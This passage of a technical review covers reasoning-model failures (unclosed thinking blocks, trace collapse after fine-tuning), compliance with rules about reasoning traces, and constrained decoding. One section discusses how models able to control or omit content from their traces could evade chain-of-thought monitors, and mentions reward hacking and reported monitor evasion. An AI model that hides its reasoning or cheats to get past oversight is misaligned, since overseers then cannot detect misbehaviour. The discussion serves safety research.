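| --- | --- | --- | --- |
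| Long reasoning | Unfinished reasoning that is still progressing | Token limit | Often |
| Loop | The same passage over and over | Token limit | Rarely |
| Early stop | Unfinished reasoning | End-of-sequence token | No |
| Empty block | Tags with nothing between them, then an answer | End-of-sequence token | No |
| Absent block | An answer with no reasoning before it | End-of-sequence token | No |
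| Parser error | A complete block and answer | End-of-sequence token | No |

The token limit explains the GLM-5.1 case. Guey and colleagues asked eleven models in twelve languages who invented things such as the radio and the telephone, and recorded which rival inventors each answer named. They allowed most models 1,500 tokens per output. With thinking on, GLM-5.1 completed about 23% of its answers and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%. The team turned thinking off for both, raised MiniMax-M2.7's limit to 3,000 tokens and generated the answers again. GLM-5.1 then completed about 95% and MiniMax-M2.7 about 99%. GLM-5.1's answers without thinking averaged 813 tokens, so the original limit would have left fewer than 700 for reasoning.

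The incomplete answers could have reversed a finding. In the final data, GLM-5.1 was the least likely of the eleven models to present one inventor as settled fact, doing so in 0.7% of answers. An answer that broke off after the first name could have looked as if it credited only that inventor. The fix also limits the results for these two models, which now describe how they answer without thinking.

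A higher token limit doesn't help much when the model is looping. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical model on 434 patient descriptions and allowed it 3,000 tokens for each. In 94 cases, their program found no acceptable diagnosis, and the model had not closed its thinking block in any of them. Of these outputs, 92 ran to the limit, and the other two were shorter but ended in exact repetition. Of the 102 outputs that had no answer after 2,000 tokens, only 8 had one by 3,000. The version of the model from before reinforcement learning failed in 93 cases, so that stage of training did not create the problem.

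Small models seem especially prone to leaving the thinking block unclosed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often never wrote the closing tag. Without a limit on their reasoning, they filled their context windows with it and scored near zero. The Mellum2 team suspects that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger ones stop much more reliably. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs, reports that many thinking models, especially Qwen models, used up an allowance of 16,000 extra tokens on some tasks without answering. Varying the allowance between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens did not enable the models to solve the benchmark's tasks.

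Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving thinking off. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this for all ten vision-language models in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, because some models looped until they ran out of tokens on a large share of items. They repeated the experiment with thinking on for two models that did finish, and got the same main results. This is a useful check, though those two models may differ from the ones that looped.

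### How fine-tuning can erase the block

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of a particular task. Most fine-tuning datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* measured how training on such data affects the thinking blocks of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained each model on 2,674 chemistry questions, whose answers included an explanation but no thinking block. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 256 chemistry questions, 256 from the math benchmark GSM8K and 256 from the coding benchmark EvalPlus, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per output.

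The study put each output in one of four categories. A valid trace is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. An empty trace has tags with nothing between them. A missing trace is one that the parser can't find, and a truncated trace begins but never properly ends. The study also reported accuracy among outputs with valid traces, to distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that rarely completes its reasoning.

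A training example without reasoning can either contain an empty thinking block or have no think tags. Qwen3-8B's default is the empty block, and the other three models leave out the tags. Here are the results before and after 2,000 steps of training with each model's default:

| Model | Valid traces, chemistry | Accuracy, chemistry | Valid traces, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
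| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 0% | 28.9% → 54.1% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 95.3% → 79.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6% → 59.2% | 23.8% → 19.9% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.5% → 41.4% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4% → 0.2% | 32.4% → 54.5% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 85.9% → 69.9% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0% → 0% | 34.0% → 53.5% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.4% |

In three of the models, chemistry accuracy rose by about 20 to 25 points while valid traces almost disappeared. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have considered the fine-tuning a success. Part of the rise probably came from better formatting. Before fine-tuning, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces were truncated and scored zero. If the model had finished them and been right as often as on the rest, it would have started at 39.6% instead of 28.9%, a difference that accounts for about 11 of the 25 points.

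The GSM8K results suggest that unfinished reasoning hurt Qwen3-8B's accuracy much more than skipped reasoning. After training, 60.2% of its traces were valid, 21.7% were empty and 18.2% were truncated. The model answered 98.4% of the questions with valid traces correctly, which accounts for 59 points of its 79.5% accuracy. If truncated outputs again scored zero, the other 20 points came from outputs with empty blocks, about 93% of which were correct. Those may have been the easier questions, but the model could evidently often solve school maths problems without the block.

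The collapse happens because fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example, given the text before it. If every example has an empty thinking block, the model learns to write the closing tag right after the opening one.

The team tested this with loss masking, which excludes chosen tokens from the training loss. They masked the empty block, so the model learned only from the answers. Qwen3-8B then produced valid traces on 81.4% of chemistry questions and 99.8% of GSM8K questions. Since the training examples were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that learning the empty block caused most of the collapse. However, chemistry accuracy was only 42.8% with masking, compared with 54.1% without it.

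Neither default format is safe for every model. After training without tags, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces on 96.3% of GSM8K questions, compared with 60.2% after training with the empty block. Llama-R1-8B did better with the empty block, producing 100% valid traces, compared with 58.6% without tags. The collapse also occurred in Qwen3-14B, and in Qwen3-8B when the team trained it on maths or code, so it wasn't specific to chemistry or to the smallest models.

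The Laguna team left empty thinking blocks out of their fine-tuning data, and their model learned to reason whenever thinking was on. Earlier in training, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or produced degenerate reasoning when a prompt offered no tools. Balancing the training data across domains fixed this, which suggests a model can learn to link the thinking block to unrelated features of the prompt.

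Olmo-3-7B behaved differently from the other three models in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. Nearly all its invalid traces were truncated, but the reason depended on the subject. In one training run without tags, 41.8% of its chemistry outputs were truncated, almost all of them at the token limit (39.8% of all chemistry outputs). On GSM8K, 55.1% were truncated, but only 0.4% reached the limit. In the rest of the truncated outputs, the model wrote its end-of-sequence token while still inside the thinking block. A higher limit might let the model finish some of the chemistry answers, but it would make almost no difference on GSM8K.

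The cause of the early stops is unknown. Olmo's template always adds an opening think tag, and the training examples ended right after a short explanation and an answer, so the model may have written both after the tag and then stopped. But another experiment counts against this account. After the team trained the models on GPT-5 mini reasoning traces that included closing tags, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces on 99.2% of chemistry questions, yet in one run, 78.9% of Olmo's GSM8K outputs were truncated, and none of those had reached the limit.

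### Forcing an answer from partial reasoning

When a model reasons for too long, the software can close the thinking block and make the model answer. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broken Chains* that cutting reasoning short can be worse than no reasoning. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on maths problems, limiting each model to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens it normally used.

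At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems when told to answer without reasoning, but only 17% with truncated reasoning. At 30%, the figures were 47% and 7%. At the 10% limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% without reasoning and 17% with it. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with its reasoning cut to a tenth of the normal length. The form of the reasoning also mattered. At the 30% limit, Gemini solved 43% when it had to reason in code and none when it had to reason in comments in ordinary language.

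Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain misleads the model because it leaves premises without conclusions, and the model invents the missing part. A simpler explanation is that the model often ran out of tokens before it wrote any answer. They don't report how many of the truncated outputs contained an answer, so their results can't rule this out. The token limits are also hard to compare across reasoning styles, because each was a percentage of what the model normally used in that style. Half of a long reasoning trace is many more tokens than half of a direct answer. The reported percentages are also consistent with a set of only 30 problems, where 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 problems.

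The clinical study by Adewuyi and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. Its cases come in pairs, and the model gets credit only if it diagnoses both correctly. With unfinished outputs counted as wrong, the model got 45.2% of pairs right when it was thinking and 53.5% when it answered directly, which resembles the *Broken Chains* result. The team's software then closed each unfinished block and gave the model up to 512 more tokens to answer. This raised the thinking score to 63.6% with the same partial reasoning, which usually already contained a diagnosis. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since direct answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, but it shows that missing answers alone can make thinking look harmful.

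Two other studies also found benefits from limited reasoning. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on images, video and interactive tasks, 13 models wrote thoughts of at most 2,048 tokens. All 13 were more accurate on images with these thoughts than without them, and all improved on an interactive game benchmark, although up to 92% of thoughts in the interactive tasks reached the limit. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compares two settings with the same overall limit of 16,384 tokens. Ending the reasoning after about 13,000 tokens, with up to 1,024 more to wrap up, raised the model's score on MathVista-Mini, a visual maths test, from 80.3 to 82.8. The Nemotron team thinks this may have cut short some repetitive loops.

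Partial reasoning therefore seems to be better than none in many settings, as long as the software reserves tokens for the answer. The hard maths problems in *Broken Chains* may be an exception, since an unfinished derivation may give the model little to base an answer on.

Forcing the thinking block to be empty can make some models less accurate than turning thinking off. In *S1Arena-MM*, Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma-based models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when given a thinking prompt followed by an empty thought than with thinking off. They wrote no reasoning in either case, and the prompts differed only by a line or a flag.

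### Checking for truncation

Guey and colleagues recommend a brief completion check for each model before a large run. Even 50 outputs would have exposed the GLM-5.1 problem. But if all 50 outputs are complete, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Checking for incomplete or missing thinking blocks requires the raw output, including its special tokens, and the stop reason. Using the stop reason alone would miss Olmo's early stops on GSM8K, because the model ended those outputs itself. Looking for a closing tag would catch them, as long as the check doesn't also require an opening tag. The output of models such as the one documented in *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 GGUF* normally has no opening tag.

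A stop reason is hard to reconstruct if nobody saved it. Adewuyi and colleagues had to convert their saved text back into tokens and count them. *Trace as State* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 182 outputs scored zero because they had no valid final answer. Of these, 60 were recorded as reaching the length limit, and another 121 had no recorded stop reason, so the team treated them as length-limited too. Only one had stopped normally and broken the answer format. Without any stop reasons, the team could have mistaken all 182 for format failures.

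To distinguish loops from long reasoning, Adewuyi and colleagues searched for a block of 8 to 32 tokens that repeats at least three times in a row. This search finds only exact repetition, so it would miss loops with small variations. Rerunning some of the outputs that were cut off at the length limit, with a higher limit, would test more directly whether more tokens help.

A thinking budget is worth testing, because the software may not apply it. In a post on vLLM's user forum, a developer reports that Qwen3.5-9B got stuck in long reasoning loops while extracting data from document images and never produced the required JSON. The developer had set a budget to prevent this, but the software did not apply it and gave no warning.

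When the budget does work, it hides how often the model would have failed to stop, so forced closings are worth counting separately. *Probability Contracts* (2026) reports no valid reasoning results from Qwen3.5-4B in its original experiment. A later test allowed up to 32,768 tokens and accepted an output only if the model ended its reasoning on its own.

The parser also needs to be tested. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* reports that its parser agreed with hand labels on all 100 outputs in a sample that included valid, empty, missing and truncated traces. For a chat system, the sample should include later turns of long conversations and streamed replies, since the bug the Laguna team found appeared only there.

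## Whether models obey rules about the reasoning itself

A model can open and close its thinking block correctly and still break a rule about how to write the reasoning inside it. A user might ask for reasoning in Spanish so that they can follow it, or in JSON so that a program can check the steps. Open-weight reasoning models mostly failed to follow such rules in 2025, and some 2026 models still do unless developers train them to comply. Researchers disagree about whether developers should do that training.

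### The same rule in the trace and in the answer

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 300 questions, each paired with one of six kinds of rule about the reasoning. The questions come from five datasets: GSM8K, the AMC and AIME maths competitions, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Programs check whether models follow each rule.

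| Rule | Requirement for the reasoning | Prompts | Compliance if a model ignores the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Use only the named language | 52 | About 27% |
| Word limit | Stay under a set number of words | 53 | Up to about 20% |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" | 49 | 0% |
| JSON | Wrap the reasoning in JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Capitals | Write in English, in capital letters only | 43 | 0% |
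| Commas | Use no commas | 56 | Close to 0% |

The language figure is as high as 27% because 14 of the 52 prompts ask for English, which most of these models use anyway.

The team set the word limit at the 20th percentile of normal trace lengths on the same dataset, because a fixed limit would be easy for a model that writes short traces and very hard for one that writes long ones. One in five ordinary traces is already that short, so a score near 20% suggests that the model ignored the rule. The main text of the paper describes a separate limit for each model, but according to the appendix, every model got the limits calculated for GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the shortest traces. The 20% baseline is therefore right only for that model. A model that writes longer traces would score below 20% if it ignored the rule, so a score of 20% could mean that it shortened some traces because of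 the rule.

The team tested six open-weight models with 14 to 671 billion parameters and gave each one every rule in two ways. In one prompt, they told the model to format its reasoning according to the rule, and the program checked the trace. In the other, they told it to write out its reasoning between special tags in the visible answer and apply the rule there.

Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the visible answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0% and 78.7%. No model ever complied with the JSON or capitals rule in its trace, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule 75% of the time in its visible answer. DeepSeek-R1 always followed the language rule. By the baselines above, a model that ignored all six rules would score up to about 8% overall. GPT-OSS-20B did little better, at 11%.

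The comparison somewhat favours the visible answer. A model has already solved the problem by the time it writes its visible reasoning, so it can be brief, and a short text has fewer chances to include a comma. The phrase "your reasoning" is also ambiguous, while the second prompt names the exact tags. In an example from Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a post about the benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B is told to reason only in Spanish. It solves the problem in English and ends its trace by planning to write the Spanish reasoning next, apparently because it thought the rule applied to its reply.

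Kwon and colleagues tried a clearer prompt that named the think tags, and compliance hardly changed. None of the three models they tested it on was a GPT-OSS model, so ambiguity may still explain some of the failures in that family, but it can't explain most of the gap for the others.

### Are harder questions worse?

Kwon and colleagues also report that models comply less on harder questions. For each model, they calculated the correlation between accuracy and trace compliance across the five datasets. It was positive for all six models, ranging from 0.387 to 0.991 with an average of 0.784.

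Each model's correlation is based on only five data points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the six do. Trace length also explains part of the pattern for some models. After the team adjusted for it, the correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.335 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.387 to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1, though it barely changed for three others.

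The six models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same prompts. Each dataset has only 53 to 73 questions, with rules assigned at random. If one dataset happened to get many language rules and few JSON rules, every model would seem more compliant on it. Pairing every question with every rule would remove this problem. Difficulty may well affect compliance, but this experiment can't measure how much.

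### Asking again

The team first tried to improve compliance with a second turn. When a trace broke the rule, they told the model so, showed it the trace and asked the question again. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%.

Much of this gain could come from having a second attempt. If a model complies with probability p, an independent retry after each failure adds p(1 − p) to the compliance rate. At the average rate of 15.6%, that is about 13 points, or less if models always break some of the rules. The improvement was largest for the word limit, and the team noticed that models often reasoned more briefly on the second turn because they were reviewing the conversation instead of solving the problem again.

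### Training on compliant traces

Fine-tuning worked better. The team generated traces with GPT-OSS-20B and edited them to follow the rules. Simple programs capitalized letters, deleted commas, and added the disclaimers and JSON, while GPT-4o translated and shortened traces. After training on 238 of these examples, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance with the capitals rule improved most clearly, from 0 to 0.35, but compliance with the JSON rule reached only 0.09. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 and lowered accuracy to 0.68.

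These examples covered the same six kinds of rule as the test, so the gains could come from practice on those rules, as with IFEval. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) checked this by fine-tuning four GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models on 240 examples with ReasonIF's rules, then testing them on a mostly different set. Average compliance on the new set rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, so some of the training carried over, but the models still broke the rules more than 90% of the time.

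*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) got much further. It first repeated the ReasonIF test on two other models. Qwen3-32B complied 13% of the time, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a 2026 model, complied 8% of the time. Both scored 0% on the JSON and capitals rules. Nemotron scored 27% on the language rule, the same score it would get by always reasoning in English.

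Their training method corrects a trace only where it goes wrong. An editor, which is either a simple program or GPT-5, finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible, usually one or two tokens. The model continues from there, and the editor steps in again if needed. The training then teaches the model the replacement tokens, with a penalty for drifting from the original model elsewhere. In the offline version, all the edits come from traces that the original model wrote. The online version keeps collecting new traces as the model improves. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

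| Training | ReasonIF rules | Three unseen rules | Olympiad maths, no rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own edited traces in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's traces | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits only, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits only, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Online editing also raised Nemotron to 96%. But near-perfect compliance with the six practised rules is weak evidence that a model will follow an unseen one. One unseen rule requires a draft answer between two tags within the trace, which is close to the format rules that extractors depend on. Untrained Qwen3-32B followed it 1% of the time, the online version 33% and the offline version 60%.

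Reinforcement learning with a format reward raised Nemotron's compliance only from 8% to 13%, and neither model learned the JSON rule. A likely reason is that a reward can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, and these models never wrote their traces in JSON.

The effect on accuracy is less clear than the last column suggests, because Yakovleva and colleagues measured accuracy without any rule in the prompt. Their model kept its skill at maths, but it might still do worse while following a rule. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on MathIF, whose problems do include rules, for six Qwen3 and Phi-4 models fine-tuned with separate sets of added weights for the trace and the answer. For Qwen3-8B, compliance with IFEval's rules in the trace rose from 39% to 76%, but accuracy on MathIF fell from 41% to 23%. All six models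 lost between 14 and 19 points of accuracy. Puerto and colleagues attribute the loss partly to a small training set and partly to an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

### Why traces ignore rules

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which puts little weight on the format of the reasoning trace. Developers do train models to follow instructions in their visible answers, which would explain why the answers follow instructions more reliably than the traces do.

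This explanation is an inference, since the team didn't compare models trained with and without RLVR. The fine-tuning results fit it, because a few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model a new skill such as writing in capitals. The models probably had the skill already but had never learned to use it in the trace. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found a similar gap between traces and answers, and also found that models control their traces less after more reinforcement learning.

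Habit seems to be part of why models break rules about their reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that Qwen3-32B assigns more than 99% probability to "Okay" as the first token of its trace, even when the prompt contains a rule about the reasoning. Starting with "Okay" already breaks a rule to write in all capitals, for example. The habit may come from reinforcement learning or from earlier training on other models' traces.

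Some newer models do much better than those in ReasonIF, but progress is uneven. Van Deventer and colleagues scored twelve models on eight rules, giving partial credit on most rules. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 for reasoning in Spanish and 0.75 for reasoning in capitals, but 0.00 for avoiding a particular word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.18 for Spanish and 0.34 for capitals, well below the older DeepSeek-V3.2. Because of the partial credit, these scores aren't directly comparable with ReasonIF's.

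### Should models be able to control their traces?

Kwon and colleagues want models to follow rules in their reasoning traces because this would make the reasoning more predictable and easier to audit. They also expect it to reduce reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut, but they don't test this.

Some evidence suggests that a reasoning trace can follow the prescribed steps and still contain poor reasoning. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft a reply, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if necessary. The model followed this procedure in 92% of its responses. But it flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it fixed about one faulty draft in nine.

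Privacy is a stronger reason to control reasoning traces. Traces often repeat confidential details from the prompt, and an attacker can sometimes trick a model into revealing its trace. Puerto and colleagues gave models a password and told them not to write it down. Their fine-tuning included no examples about privacy, yet it cut the rate of leaks in Qwen3-14B's traces from 88% to 10%. The model also got better at giving the protected information to users who supplied the right password.

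The argument against models controlling their reasoning comes from AI safety. Developers monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. OpenAI warns that if models could deliberately change or hide their reasoning, monitoring would become less reliable and evaluations might overestimate how safe a model is. On this view, poor compliance with rules about the trace is reassuring, but it may not last. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that compliance with one set of trace rules rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed unsure why. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when told to do so.

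The disagreement depends partly on how closely following a rule about capitals or JSON is related to hiding a plan. Van Deventer and colleagues found that the models good at adding things to their reasoning traces or changing their style were often not the ones good at leaving things out. Models that complied better with rules about additions and style mostly had traces that were easier to monitor. Results for models good at leaving things out were mixed, and in some tests these models were harder to monitor. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only twelve models and none were trying to deceive anyone. But it does mean that a single compliance score is a poor measure of the safety risk.

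It may be hard to teach models harmless control over their reasoning without also teaching the harmful kind. Nishimura-Gasparian trained models on ReasonIF's six rules, only two of which, on commas and length, ask a model to leave anything out. Avoiding particular words was still among the skills that improved most on new rules. He has not shown that this makes the models harder to monitor, but keeping a password out of a reasoning trace is similar to keeping evidence of cheating out of it, so training that protects privacy could also weaken monitoring.

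## Enforcing a format during generation

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a format rule, so the model can't omit a closing tag or add a comment after its answer. Its effect on the answer itself is harder to establish, and two papers from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

### Blocking one token at a time

A developer first writes the rule as a grammar, a formal description of every valid output. For the egg problem, the grammar might require an opening answer tag, a whole number and a closing answer tag, with nothing before or after. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid output, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and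 then renormalises the rest, which means scaling them up so that they add up to one again:

**p′(token) = p(token) / α for an allowed token, and 0 for any other**

Here p is the model's own probability given the text so far, and α is the sum of p over all allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass. In this invented run, "91" is a single token:

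| Step | Model's probabilities | Allowed tokens | α | After renormalising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "There" 0.70, "The" 0.20, OPEN-ANSWER 0.10 | OPEN-ANSWER | 0.10 | OPEN-ANSWER 1.00 |
| 2 | "91" 0.60, "96" 0.20, "ninety" 0.20 | Numbers | 0.80 | "91" 0.75, "96" 0.25 |
| 3 | CLOSE-ANSWER 0.90, "eggs" 0.10 | CLOSE-ANSWER or more digits | 0.90 | CLOSE-ANSWER 1.00 |

The constraint raises the probability of this exact output from 5.4% (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90) to 75%. In general, constrained decoding divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the α values along its path, which is 0.072 here.

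The method needs the model's full probability distribution at every step, so users of a commercial model can use it only if the provider offers it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of data extraction from documents.

### Valid tokens and valid outputs

The parser allows a token if at least one valid output could follow it, however unlikely that output is. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The model would then reach a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The parser allows both tokens, so constrained decoding picks A 90% of the time and then has to force an ending that the model would almost never write after A.

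Sampling from the model's valid outputs would instead go through B about 91% of the time. The model writes a valid output through A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and through B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so B accounts for 0.09 / 0.099 of its valid outputs.

The bias can also come from the shape of the grammar alone. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the grammar accepts any five-digit string that starts with 1, plus the string 00000. All 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should appear with probability 1/17. Constrained decoding produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only 0s.

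*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example closer to practice. If a model is about to write "89,000" where the grammar permits only digits, blocking the comma may lead it to write "890000" instead of "89000".

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this bias. It aims to keep the relative probability of any two valid outputs the same as under the unconstrained model, a goal *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. The simplest method is to generate freely and discard outputs until one is valid, but this takes about ten attempts on average in the A/B example. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed instead multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the rest of the output will be valid. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, which produces the right shares after renormalising.

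Nobody knows those chances in advance. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts by overestimating them and lowers its estimates whenever a sample runs into an invalid continuation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the algorithm can take thousands of samples to start converging. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists several other approximations to exact sampling, which is intractable. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the ordinary blocking and trains the model with it switched on, so that the model can learn to avoid openings like A.

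However, reproducing the model's own distribution does not guarantee a correct answer. If the valid ending after A is correct, ordinary constrained decoding produces it 90% of the time and grammar-aligned decoding only 9%.

### A proof that the correct answer can't lose

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking doesn't harm a model's answers if the prompt stays the same. Their proof fixes the prompt and the reasoning trace, and considers the probability of the correct answer Y, which has n tokens:

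**P(Y with the constraint) = P(Y without it) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)**

Every α is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't make the probability smaller. The proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the grammar. If the software blocks at least one token that the model might have written while generating Y, the probability strictly rises.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how much the wrong answers gain. Suppose each first token in the A/B example has one valid ending, and the answer is wrong after A and correct after B.

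| Method | Correct and valid | Wrong but valid | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| Constrained decoding | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Sampling among valid outputs | 91% | 9% | 0% |

As the proof implies, constrained decoding raises the probability of a correct answer, from 9% to 10%. But it also turns nearly all the invalid outputs into validly formatted wrong answers. Without the constraint, a pipeline could detect invalid outputs and retry until it got a valid one, which would be correct 91% of the time.

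The result also holds when the grammar covers the reasoning, not only when the reasoning trace is fixed. Blocking raises the probability of every valid output, so it can't lower the share of outputs that are both valid and correct. This assumes that a correct answer in an invalid output counts as wrong. If a scorer would have accepted some of those outputs, enforcement can lower accuracy.

### Matched experiments

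Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten that solved the problems and one that served only as an extractor. They gave each model the same prompt with and without enforcement, and distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the form, such as a JSON object, but lets the answer be any string. A validity constraint also uses something known about the answer, such as that it must be an integer from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model reasons.

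In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. They either reasoned inside a field of the JSON object or reasoned freely first and then gave only the answer as JSON. The validity constraint required exactly four letters. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Model | Place of reasoning | No constraint | Format | Format and validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Inside JSON | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
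| Llama 3 8B | Before JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Inside JSON | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Before JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint helped a lot only where the model otherwise broke the format. Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 23.1% to 86.7% came mostly from fixing the format, since the model could clearly do the task. The strict scoring rejected JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the marks around a block of code), which many extractors accept. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, only 0.2% of JSON outputs parsed without enforcement, and accuracy was 0%. With format and validity constraints, its accuracy rose to 86.7%.

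The validity constraint produced more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B. Sometimes it corrected a real error. In one trace, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule changed this to "oyaa". In other cases, the constraint only removed the spaces from "h e n e", which a less strict verifier could have ignored.

Llama 3 8B's score depended far more on where it reasoned than on either constraint. With both constraints, the model scored 71.0% when it reasoned freely first and 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON. This gap may be partly due to shorter reasoning inside the JSON. Qwen3-1.7B, which showed a similar gap, averaged only 73 tokens inside the JSON, compared with 157 when it reasoned first.

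The reasoning constraint forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On 2026 AIME problems, this raised three models' accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. If the set had the competition's usual 30 problems, that drop, the largest change, amounts to about two problems, so none of these effects is well established.

In a small test in the paper's appendix, the prompt told models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the grammar contradicted the prompt by allowing only synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, although the model could still express either sentiment. The paper presents this as promising for filtering prohibited words, but it also shows that blocking a model's preferred wording can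 change the substance of its answer.

### Why another team blames the blocking

Reddy and colleagues conclude that blocking causes most of the accuracy loss when a format is required. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 hard maths problems. Qwen2.5-14B solved 70.8% of the problems when the prompt described the JSON format, and 47.6% when software also enforced it. The other five models lost between 9 and 28 percentage points.

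The 70.8%, however, counts correct answers in any form. The paper's main results also require valid JSON, and by that standard the same model scored 47.0% without enforcement. If both figures come from the same prompt, enforcement changed the strict score by less than a point. Across the six models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.4.

The two teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On these problems, enforcement caused almost no loss of accuracy under strict scoring, as the proof predicts. But about 24% of Qwen2.5-14B's unconstrained outputs contained a correct answer in an invalid form, and enforcement barely increased the number of valid correct answers. A developer whose extractor could read the malformed outputs would have recovered more correct answers without enforcement.

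One of Reddy and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account. On GSM8K, enforcement lowered Qwen2.5-14B's strict score from 91.1% to 86.4%. According to the proof, this couldn't happen if the only change were blocking invalid outputs, so something else probably differed. For example, the prompt may have changed, or the enforcement program may have blocked some valid outputs.

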